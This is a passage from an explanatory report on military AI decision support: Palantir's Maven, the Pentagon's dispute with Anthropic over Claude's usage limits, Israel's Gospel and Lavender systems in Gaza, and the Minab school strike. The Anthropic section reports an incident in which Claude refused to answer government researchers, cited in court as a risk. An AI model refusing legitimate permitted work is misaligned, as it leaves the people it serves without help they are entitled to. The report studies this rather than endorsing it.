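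CSIS reviewed unpublished Palantir documents that list several such tools. One works with documents users upload, another gives assistants access to an organisation's own information, and a third lets staff build functions on top of an LLM without writing code. Maven also helps with the slow process of deciding which intelligence an ally may see. In a 2023 Palantir demonstration, an analyst asks an assistant about the battlefield, receives suggested courses of action and carries part of the plan forward in the same window. Palantir was still planning the functions it showed, though they resemble what Batir describes.

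These answers are harder to check than a yellow box, which an analyst can compare with the image in seconds. If an LLM concludes from 3,000 detections that a brigade is preparing to withdraw, the analyst would have to find out which detections it used and whether they were right. Scattered errors may have little effect on such a conclusion. But if the recognition software mistakes fuel lorries for launchers whenever it snows, a snowy week will produce a convincing pattern of launchers where there are none.

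### Twenty people and a thousand targets

The best-known figure about Maven comes from Probasco's study, which compared the 18th Airborne Corps with the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many people consider that cell the most efficient in American military history. Probasco reports that the corps matched its performance with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, whereas the earlier cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

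The meaning of "performance" is unclear here because Probasco does not report either cell's targets per hour, the time from detection to firing, or the rate of wrong identifications. She explains that the system's details were not her subject and were unsuitable for publication. Her evidence is mainly interviews from June 2023 to February 2024 and one development exercise that her team attended.

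The conditions also differed. The 2003 cell worked in a war, among civilians and against an enemy trying to hide. The Scarlet Dragon exercises began with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets. They could show how fast 20 people moved a request through the system, but they revealed very little about how often those people would mistake a house for a barracks. At least 21 companies helped develop the software, and some of their engineers worked alongside the soldiers during exercises. Probasco does not specify whether the 20 people included any of these engineers, or what all of the 2,000 did.

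Later accounts are less careful. In 2026 Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco wrote that the work had "required" 2,000 people in 2003, which is a stronger claim than saying the cell benefited from them. A large saving in labour is still plausible. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, recalls staff moving detections by hand among eight or nine systems, and software can do nearly all of that. But comparing 20 people with 2,000 shows only the saving in labour, not whether the quality stayed the same.

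CSIS credits Maven with helping American forces to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, ten times what had been possible before. It doesn't give the earlier figure or explain how the targets were counted. A thousand targets a day averages one every 86 seconds, but staff did not necessarily spend 86 seconds on each, because many people worked at once and an opening attack can use a list prepared over weeks. Without knowing how many of the targets were new that day, nobody can tell how much of the pace was due to Maven. An anonymous official in Manson's book credits image recognition with a tenfold increase in targeting speed and LLMs with a further fivefold increase, also without a published measurement.

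Probasco reports that army leaders hope for a higher rate, with firing units making 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting both targets chosen and targets dismissed. If a cell of 20 divided these equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. At 1,000 a day, with 20 people on duty round the clock, each decision could take almost half an hour of one person's time. Enough staff could therefore review the total from Iran carefully, but the hourly goal would leave hardly any time for review.

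### Does speed cost rigour?

CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". It infers this from users' ability to validate the labels that AI produces. That is a weak argument, because being able to validate labels is no evidence of how well users do it.

Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, said in March 2026 that staff used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and only 3% analysing it. If software does the gathering, an analyst on a ten-hour shift could go from 18 minutes of analysis to nearly ten hours. This assumes that the staff stays the same size. If Cukor's rough figure applied to a staff of 2,000, they did as much analysis as 60 people working on nothing else. A cell of 20 can do at most a third of that, so the software has to do the rest of the analysis.

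About a week into Maven's first combat trials, the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, which cites Defense One. That figure describes a very early version and does not separate false alarms from misses. Validating the software's detections would have let analysts reject false alarms, but not find objects the software had missed.

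CSIS says Maven's performance has improved dramatically since the 2023–2024 exercises, but it cites no accuracy rate. The programme hired MORSE Corporation to test the software continuously, so the Pentagon presumably has more recent accuracy figures. Publishing them would support CSIS's claim better than further counts of targets would.

A single accuracy rate would still hide how accuracy varies with conditions. Soldiers told Probasco's team that an algorithm had got worse when the weather changed, and that they had worked with the developers to improve it. Operators also switched algorithms off when they noticed that accuracy had fallen. This is evidence for CSIS's view, since these users did not accept whatever the software produced. But they had engineers at hand and a 90-day development cycle. An officer at another headquarters who has just received the software may not know how well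 it works in snow.

Even Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who want more of this software, worry about automation bias and hurried judgement. People have also asked how much staff relied on Maven before the strike on a school in Minab during the Iran war.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot, while AI can turn hours or even days of work into seconds. Both statements may be true, but an officer can make the final decision and still know very little about the target, especially if a colleague would have found a mistake during the hours that AI saved.

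### From targeting to budgets

More than 20,000 people reportedly used Maven in May 2025. Palantir claims that the number has doubled every six months for over two years, and CSIS infers about 80,000 users in 2026 from that growth rate. NATO allies also use Maven, and some had already joined a Scarlet Dragon exercise in 2023. The software helped make this possible by limiting what each user sees according to role and security clearance.

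By September 2026, all US combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American forces around the world, were using Maven to analyse intelligence and operations data, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. Stanley said the Pentagon was finding more uses for it in logistics, force readiness, supply chains and budgeting. He said the war in Iran had shown that planners needed to compare operations with a 90-day picture of the munitions in stock. He also said that commanders who used to wait hours for new satellite images now get them within minutes, with possible targets already marked.

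In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, wrote that Maven would become a program of record, a formally approved programme in the Pentagon's budget. The budget request for 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system, the Joint Fires Network. Both systems support CJADC2, the plan to link all the military services. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found in April 2025 that the Pentagon had no framework for guiding that plan and had not set out how to track progress towards concrete goals.

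### The dispute with Anthropic

At the start of 2026, Maven's LLM functions ran on Claude, a model made by Anthropic, the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered an "any lawful use" clause for every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

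Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to carry out lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. The company also believed that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon objected to any supplier setting the limits. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. The objection is a serious one, since elected governments, not software companies, answer for military decisions. Amodei himself accepted that the department makes those decisions rather than private companies.

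The wording mattered because a use can be lawful without any human review. Pentagon policy permits autonomous weapons, so "any lawful use" could include Claude directing one. But Anthropic's limits did not guarantee review either, because they existed only in the contract. The company could not enforce them technically or see directly how the department used the model.

On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk. The department then relied on two different laws to exclude it, and the courts have disagreed about the result:

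- In California, a district judge ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had failed to meet the first law's definition of a supply chain risk. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. She also stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose its supplier.
- In Washington, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September under the second law. It held that the case turned "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

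The appeals court accepted the Pentagon's fear that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency. The District Court for the Northern District of California records an incident in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and says Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. The incident is poor evidence about the military version, but the general worry is reasonable, because a model that refuses a legitimate request at the wrong moment can cause a miss, just as an unreliable autonomous weapon can cause a false alarm.

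On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed several earlier rulings that favoured the government (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The designation stands for now, and the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that contractors who rely on Claude for government work face legal risk and disruption (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

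The two sides still describe the restrictions differently. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. He also said the Pentagon no longer uses Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His description of the terms is hard to reconcile with the court record, in which only two restrictions remained in dispute, though he may have meant earlier terms. It also fits badly with reports that American forces used Claude through Maven in the Iran war.

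SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to provide AI for classified networks. OpenAI says its contracts with the Pentagon also prohibit mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If that is accurate, the Pentagon has accepted limits from one supplier much like those it refused from another, unless the exact wording makes a difference.

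Michael has promised that the Pentagon will never again depend on a single model, and Palantir says its software works with many. Having several suppliers would protect Maven if it lost any one of them. But models make different mistakes, so analysts who have learned where Claude tends to go wrong will have to learn its replacement's weaknesses.

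## Israel's Gospel and Lavender systems in Gaza

Gospel and Lavender are Israeli decision support systems for finding targets in Gaza. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommends buildings and other sites to attack. Lavender reportedly scores people by how likely they are to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or to Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. A score like Lavender's is much harder to check than Maven's label on a launcher, because a picture can't show whether a man belongs to an armed group.

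Public knowledge of Gospel and Lavender comes mainly from the Israeli military's statements and from two Israeli sister publications, +972 Magazine and Local Call, whose reporters interviewed unnamed intelligence officers. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, found little public information about what data the systems process and how. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by RUSI, a defence institute in London, adds that outsiders cannot fully test the officers' claims unless the military gives them access.

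### Gospel and the supply of targets

In 2019 the Israeli military created a division of several hundred officers and soldiers to produce targets faster with AI. Aviv Kochavi, then chief of staff, later said that the military used to create 50 targets a year in Gaza and that its new "machine" produced 100 a day during the May 2021 operation. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that these are rates of proposing targets, not of striking them.

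Officers interviewed for +972 Magazine's *'A mass assassination factory'* (November 2023) said that the targets Gospel recommends include the homes of suspected members of armed groups. Each target has a file that gives the number of civilians an attack would probably kill. A person looks at the target before the attack but does not have to spend long on it. One member of the division said the staff worked through a checklist, had no time to examine targets in depth and felt judged by how many they produced.

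In the first 35 days of the war, the Israeli military attacked 15,000 targets, or about 430 a day. In 2014 it attacked at most 6,231 in 51 days, or about 120 a day. Officers who served in 2014 and 2021 told +972 Magazine that the air force had run out of militarily valuable targets within weeks. It isn't known how many of the 15,000 came from Gospel, but automatic recommendations would help explain why the military didn't run out this time. A shortage of targets used to limit the bombing. Without that shortage, the limit depends on how many recommendations reviewers reject and how much civilian harm commanders accept.

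### How Lavender scores people

Taylor Kate Woodcock, a legal researcher, and Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist, published a paper on Lavender in June 2026 and described the system in a September interview, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*. Rehak lists phone locations, communications, camera footage, payments and family ties among the data Israel holds on people in Gaza. He says the software combines them using positive-unlabelled learning. Developers give it examples of known members and a much larger group of people whose status is unknown. It learns which patterns set the known members apart and gives everyone a score from 1 to 100. The method suits an army that knows some of its enemies but has no list of confirmed civilians. But without such a list, it is hard to measure how often the software mistakes a civilian for a member.

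The users then set a threshold, and everyone who scores above it becomes a potential target. Suppose 1,000 people score above 80 and 50 of them are civilians. Lowering the threshold to 70 might add another 1,000 people, of whom 300 are civilians. The error rate for the whole list would rise from 5% to 17.5%, but among the added names it would be 30%. An army that lowers the threshold to get more targets therefore adds the people the software is most likely to have misidentified.

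The reported inputs include communication patterns, names and nicknames, and devices once linked to militants, according to Emelie Andersin's October 2025 legal analysis for the Lieber Institute, *Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) found that four digital tools used in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* reports that Human Rights Watch researchers also examined military publications describing methods that treat shared chat groups and repeated changes of phone or address as signs of membership, though they could not fully establish Lavender's own inputs. If Lavender uses such signs, it is relying on evidence that is not independent. A man whose home has been bombed may move twice, borrow his cousin's phone and join a chat group about where to find water. Software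 that treats these as separate pieces of evidence is double counting, because they all result from the same bombing.

### Two accounts of the review

The April 2024 investigation by +972 and Local Call rests on interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers, who said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in the first weeks of the war. According to an extract in Longreads' *Lavender the AI Machine Directing Israel's Bombing Spree in Gaza* (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to check thoroughly why the software had chosen someone or to examine the underlying intelligence. Sources also described an internal assessment in which roughly one identification in ten was wrong. One officer told the reporters that he spent about 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of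 approval", as quoted in TRT World's *Israel's AI system 'Lavender' decides who lives and dies in Gaza*.

The Israeli military (the IDF) denied this in a response to the Guardian. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said the database was not a list of operatives it had confirmed as lawful targets. In June 2024 it added that its data tools do not generate orders for strikes. The accounts differ at almost every step:

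| Step | What the officers reported | What the military says |
|---|---|---|
| Listing a person | Lavender scores people, and those above the threshold go on a list | A database brings together intelligence on operatives and confirms nobody as a target |
| Checking the person | About 20 seconds, mainly to confirm that the target is male | Analysts independently verify that the target meets the legal definition and further restrictions |
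| Locating the person | A tracking system, Where's Daddy, reports when he enters his home | No description in its response |
| Weighing civilian harm | Early rules allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior operative | Each strike gets its own assessment, with no general allowance |
| Approving the strike | Officers had approval to adopt the lists | An authorised officer must approve |

The military and the officers contradict each other on whether the software scores people. Their accounts of the review could both be accurate, since the military mostly describes what its directives require and the officers describe what they did. The 20 seconds also cover only one officer's work at one stage. Someone else may have spent longer on the same target, for example estimating how many people were in the house.

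The figures are no more certain for having been repeated by many outlets. Fortune (2024) reported that +972 had shared its accounts with the Guardian, so both publications relied on the same six officers.

Later work has added more legal argument than measurement. Andersin acknowledges that her conclusions depend on the reports being correct. In September 2026, *Naza*, a documentary with testimony from soldiers, won the special jury prize at the Venice film festival. Yuval Abraham, who wrote the 2024 investigation, directed it with Rachel Szor. The testimony deserves attention, but it comes through the same journalist. As of October 2026, no independent body had audited the 10% figure.

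A newer +972 article claims that the military had examined only about 150 cases by August 2026, after tens of thousands of attacks, and that it records as a terrorist everyone killed after being marked by the software. This comes from a second-hand summary by the Turkish state broadcaster, TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*, so it needs confirming. If it is true, the military's records cannot reveal false alarms, because they count the killing of a wrongly marked man as a success.

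### A thousand names in under six hours

At a 10% error rate, a list of 1,000 names contains about 100 errors. One reviewer spending 20 seconds on each name would finish the list in about five and a half hours. The full 37,000 names would include about 3,700 errors, and 20 reviewers working at the same pace could finish them all in just over ten hours.

In 20 seconds, a reviewer can read a name, see whether the person is a man or a woman, and perhaps notice an implausible age. Suppose a list of 1,000 names includes 100 people listed by mistake, 20 of them women, and the reviewer rejects those 20. The remaining 980 names still include 80 errors, so the error rate falls only from 10% to about 8%. If all 100 people listed by mistake are men, checking sex removes none of them.

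In that time, the reviewer cannot learn that the marked man gave his phone to his brother last year, shares a nickname with a fighter, or called a Hamas member because they are cousins. To find out, he would have to listen to the calls, compare dates or ask a colleague with other sources. If he sees only the record that produced the score, his agreement adds no evidence.

The 10% figure depends on what the assessors counted as an error. Officers said the definition of a Hamas operative had widened, and according to the Lieber Institute article, police and civil defence workers came to be identified as members. An assessor who used the wider definition would have counted a policeman as a correct identification. If nine in ten of the 37,000 were correct, Lavender had found 33,300 members, more than the roughly 30,000 that Israel estimated Hamas had in Gaza. The difference may be due to members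 of Islamic Jihad or to the wider definition. The 10% figure also does not account for members Lavender missed because they scored below the threshold.

The military may have been able to spend longer on each name. Half an hour for each of the 37,000 comes to 18,500 hours, or a little over nine ten-hour days each for 200 people. The targeting division had hundreds of staff, though they had other work and not all of them would have been qualified. A ship's crew with a missile 40 seconds away can't take longer to decide, but analysts can check a man's membership of an armed group days before anyone looks for him, because it rarely changes from one hour to the next. The decision becomes urgent only once he has been located, and the remaining minutes are best spent finding out who is with him.

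### Formal approval and effective review

Formal approval of a strike means that an authorised person agreed to it beforehand, while effective review means that this person would probably have refused if the target had been wrong. Effective review requires evidence beyond the recommendation, enough time to use it, and superiors who accept a refusal.

A signature proves formal approval but not effective review. If a reviewer approves 1,000 names and 100 are wrong, the signatures on those 100 look the same as the rest. By the officers' account, Lavender was decision support because a person approved each target, but for a man wrongly listed the result was close to automatic action. The military describes independent examination by an analyst, which would be an effective review if analysts carried it out. The military could support its case by publishing how long analysts spend on a target and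 what share of recommendations they reject.

Formal approval still has some value because it identifies a person who must answer for the decision and gives that person the power to stop it. But it can also shift blame onto an officer who had no realistic chance of finding a mistake.

### The ICRC's recommendations

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to protect people affected by war, has tried to spell out what effective review requires. Its April 2025 submission to the UN contains 16 preliminary recommendations on military decision support, according to the ICRC's *AI in Military Decision Making*. In the ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the main ones include:

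- Armed forces should first ask whether a task suits such a tool at all, and should use it only for tasks and conditions in which they have tested it. They must never build one into the command and control of nuclear weapons.
- The display should show how the inputs led to the result and how recent the data are. Users must be able to challenge the result, and the display should not overwhelm them.
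- The data should represent the place where the system will operate, including where civilians live and how they move.
- Developers should test the software together with its users, allow for enemy deception and automation bias, and test again if its use changes or its results disappoint.
- States should review the legality of these systems and repeat the review when a system or its use changes.
- No system may feed recommendations directly into weapons that attack people without further human intervention.

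If frequent changes of address raise a person's Lavender score, a model built on pre-war data may become unreliable once most of the population has fled. The ICRC warns more generally that training data can quickly lose their value when a conflict begins.

The ICRC addresses the reviewer's problem more directly in its comments on *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report it commissioned from Arthur Holland Michel. It calls for systems that let users check a result against another source and leave them enough time to deliberate. It says that relying on one system's output alone is unlikely to satisfy the legal duty to assess the available information before an attack. It also mentions "tactical patience", the practice of slowing down to reduce civilian casualties.

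Guyot and Moyes (2026), in *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, call on states to halt AI-driven target recommendations until international rules exist. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for a moratorium and says that the speed and scale of such systems must not exceed what their users can mentally handle. By that standard, the number of recommendations should depend on how many people are reviewing them.

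Supporters argue that these tools can also help reduce civilian harm. The Israeli military says its systems make intelligence more accurate and reduce mistakes. The ICRC accepts that well-designed systems, carefully used, may protect civilians. Software can estimate civilian casualties before an attack, help choose a weapon that causes less damage, track where civilians are, and recognise protective emblems such as the red cross. A ban on all decision support would also remove these uses.

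Whether such tools save lives depends on what commanders do with the results. According to the officers, Gospel's target files already contained an estimate of civilian deaths, and a general directive set the number the army would accept. The military denies using such categories to approve individual strikes. If the officers are right, the army would have rejected a strike correctly predicted to kill 12 civilians under a limit of five and approved it under a limit of 15.

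## The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war in Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in the south of the country, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The US target database still described the building as a naval facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. People chose the target, using the Maven Smart System as decision support. They did not have to hurry, because a building does not move and the United States chose when to begin the war.

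### From naval compound to first-day target

The school stood on land that had belonged to a Guard compound. In satellite images from 2013, the school and the base share one compound, according to the American news site Straight Arrow News, but images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance to the school. The school operated openly, and the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation from September 2026, describes a 2018 image with brightly painted walls, a football pitch, rows for school assembly and play markings on the ground.

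In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and wrote a remark about them in a digital tool that was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets. Nobody told the commanders. Intelligence staff reviewed the building several more times in the following years but never updated the database. These details come from an earlier Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times. *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* also relays a New York Times account in which an analyst recognised that the building appeared to be a school and told one other person.

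As the war approached, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming first assault. Pentagon officials looked for strikes that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the Guard's navy ranked high because it can disrupt shipping in the Persian Gulf. Staff loaded the Minab site into Maven with its old classification, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. A target then normally passes through intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews, but nobody in this chain stopped the strike.

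The New York Times also reported that targeting staff used images that nobody had updated for seven years. They would therefore date from about 2019, when the fence had been there for about three years and the playground markings for at least one. If both reports are right, even the outdated images probably showed a school. A newer photograph would have helped only if somebody had looked at it and asked what the building was for.

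### MIDB and MARS

The official database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and often depends on manual data entry. An unpublished April 2026 version of the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, which Bloomberg reviewed, calls the MIDB the authoritative store of general military and target intelligence worldwide. The database contains information on installations, forces and population concentrations, and is the national database for both target lists and no-strike lists.

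Keeping both lists in one place makes comparing them a weaker safeguard. If MIDB records a school as a naval facility, the same error that makes the school a candidate for the target list will probably also keep it off the no-strike list, so an officer who compares the lists will find no conflict.

In 2020 the Government Accountability Office found that MIDB had "long-standing deficiencies" and could not meet current needs. Its replacement, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), is meant to automate more of the work, but the changeover is years behind schedule. The military now uses both systems, but authoritative targeting data still depend on MIDB. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which is responsible for them, did not directly answer Bloomberg's questions about the delay or the mislabelled school.

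The missing link to the analyst's tool was a known kind of problem. People familiar with the systems told Bloomberg that at least two of those in which analysts record remarks about images have historically had no connection to the target database. The doctrine states that "no single interoperable solution has emerged or been established" for targeting and that the military should not rely on local databases.

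Old records are also common in places where the United States has not recently fought. In the mid-2010s, some targeting data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old, and intelligence staff worked double shifts and weekends to update it by hand. In 2017, when relations with North Korea deteriorated, the agencies began renewing several thousand outdated target records there. Even with satellites and other sources, they needed more than a year for the critical ones. If "several thousand" means 3,000 and the work took a year, staff renewed about 250 a month, and a list of 1,000 targets would have taken them four months. That work can't be done in the last week before a war, so most of the useful time for reviewing a fixed site comes in the years when nobody is planning to attack it.

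### The last checks before the strike

Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg that the strike resulted from small failures that added up, including haste. In past conflicts, staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, which included judging how each target served the aims of the operation. Before the attack on Iran, they did much of this work in several minutes using Maven. Lawyers and commanders still reviewed the targets afterwards, but they started from a list that staff had put together very quickly.

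Some staff at Central Command also expected Maven to flag old information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. Officials could not explain where this expectation came from. It is a form of automation bias. Suppose the software had flagged 90% of outdated records and 5% of current ones. The absence of a flag would then have cut the odds that a record was outdated to about a tenth of their previous value. But if the software had no such check, it would flag no records at all, and the absence of a flag would not be evidence that a record was current.

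Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but said that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them. Palantir may well be right about the contract. People had given the building the wrong label years earlier, and none of the officials' accounts describes an AI model mistaking a school for a barracks. But Palantir had former senior officers working at Central Command's headquarters, so it was well placed to find out what users thought the software did.

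Hegseth had dismantled most of the units that work to reduce civilian harm, which the Biden administration had built up after a drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians in August 2021. Their staff fell by about 90%, to fewer than 20. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, though Straight Arrow News, citing ProPublica, reports that the command later refilled a few posts for the Iran campaign. No member of the team reviewed the Minab site. Officials attributed this both to the cuts and to a decision to keep the team out of planning.

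Such a review was not mandatory, but it had become routine. It includes mapping the civilian surroundings, estimating who is present and working out less dangerous ways to strike. At half an hour per target, a team of ten working ten-hour days would need five days to review 1,000 targets. The officials did not know whether a review would have raised doubts about Minab. Someone mapping the civilians around the building would probably at least have looked at the building itself, but this is a guess, since the reviewers never got the file.

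The most serious allegation concerns senior commanders. In July, CNN reported that the Pentagon's targeting systems had marked some Iranian target records as outdated and in need of review. According to Straight Arrow News's summary of the report, three sources said that senior commanders approved some strikes anyway, and two said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the school strike. American officials neither confirmed nor denied the report.

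Commanders also had a procedure for such doubts, called target vetting. After a command has assembled its target list, officials can check the accuracy of the intelligence, look at new images and discuss disagreements about what a target is. Vetting is optional under the doctrine, but one former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg it would be "unthinkable" to omit it for the first day of a campaign. Central Command did vet targets before the war, but the school remained on the list.

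### The sources and the unreleased report

Nearly everything known about what happened inside the American system comes from unnamed sources, including the 2019 remark, the later reviews that changed nothing, the cut from hours to minutes, the expectations about Maven and the warnings that commanders allegedly bypassed. Bloomberg's September account is strong because it drew on officials directly involved in the investigation and more than two dozen other people, but it is still the work of a single news organisation. Other outlets that say the military relied too heavily on AI are usually repeating Bloomberg. The sources may also have had reasons to stress one failure over another, since blaming the software or the schedule draws attention away from whoever left the database uncorrected.

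Other parts of the story are easier to confirm. Anyone can buy the satellite images, and the criticism of MIDB was public six years before the strike. American responsibility is also well supported, though the government has not publicly accepted it. Officials told Bloomberg that some Pentagon staff knew within hours. Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial military inquiry had found American forces likely responsible, as Stewart and Ali (2026) recall in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. President Trump first blamed Iran, and on 14 July he told Fox News that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

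Admiral Cooper of Central Command ordered a full investigation in March and appointed an Air Force general from outside his command to lead it. Investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. One person told Bloomberg that the general's report went to Central Command in April. In October, advisers to Hegseth were planning to hold it back until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Asked about the victims' families on 20 October, Hegseth said that the investigation was still going on and that he would release it "when it's time", according to a transcript by the journalist Rupar (2026).

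The elections have passed, and as of early December 2026 no news outlet appears to have reported that the findings were released. A clause in the House of Representatives' defence policy bill would make the Pentagon send its final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. The Senate's draft has a similar aim, but Congress was still negotiating the bill in mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). The House clause is also weak, because the 30 days would not begin while the Pentagon describes the investigation as unfinished.

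The number of deaths remains uncertain too. In early March a panel of UN experts, citing reports, said that more than 160 children had died, as Global News reported. By June, ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026) gave more than 165 deaths in all. The main counts differ as follows:

| Source of the count | Children | All deaths |
|---|---|---|
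| Iranian state media | At least 168 | At least 182, including 14 teachers |
| Amnesty International | 120 | 156 |
| Bloomberg, June | About 120 | Nearly 200 |
| Bloomberg, September | At least 123 | More than 150 |
| Iranian officials, as cited by Reuters in September | About 120 | More than 150 |

The later counts agree fairly well that about 120 of the dead were children. Early reports may have counted all the dead as pupils. Iran's Mehr News Agency, which is not a neutral source, reported a breakdown by Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, that also adds up to 156. The breakdown lists 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents who were trying to get their children out, a school driver, a pharmacy technician from a nearby clinic and a teacher's unborn child.

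### The duty to verify a target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not one. Under Article 52, when in doubt, they must presume that a building such as a school is not contributing to military action.

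The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, so the treaty itself does not bind the country. Customary international law, which arises from what states generally do and accept as law, contains much the same duty. The ICRC's 2005 study of customary law lists it as Rule 16, which requires each party to a conflict to do everything feasible to verify that targets are military objectives.

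States commonly take "feasible" precautions to mean those that are practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including the military circumstances. Planners who choose both the building and the day of the strike can obtain a recent image and look at it, while a crew with 40 seconds to act can do very little. Human Rights Watch's *Middle East conflict attacks on civilians and harms to children must end* (2026) concluded that the United States appeared not to have taken all feasible precautions at Minab and called for a war crimes investigation.

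On 17 September, the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran went further and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that the strike was the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires.

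In *UN Report*, an article for the campaigning site Antiwar.com, Anzalone (2026) writes that the mission found the United States intentionally targeted the school. This summary is easy to misunderstand. The mission rejected the explanation that the missiles had been aimed at the base next door and missed. It concluded that the planners were reckless, meaning that they knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and went ahead regardless. It did not find that they knew children were inside.

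Recklessness is the part of the finding that most needs evidence from inside the Pentagon. CNN's report supports it if commanders did bypass warnings that records were outdated. But knowing that some records on a long list are old is different from knowing that this one is doubtful, and a court trying an individual officer would have to decide whether the general knowledge was enough. The analyst's remark shows that somebody in the American government had noticed the change, but the people who approved the strike may never have seen it.

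According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission also said that the United States had relied on inadequately verified intelligence suggesting a senior Iranian commander was at the site. This is hard to reconcile with the officials' explanation. A person can come or go within hours, whereas a building's function changes over years, so the two claims call for different checks. Both could be true, since a report about the commander may have added urgency to a target already on the list, but only the Pentagon's report could clear this up.

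### Did the reviewers fail, or did they lack the means to review?

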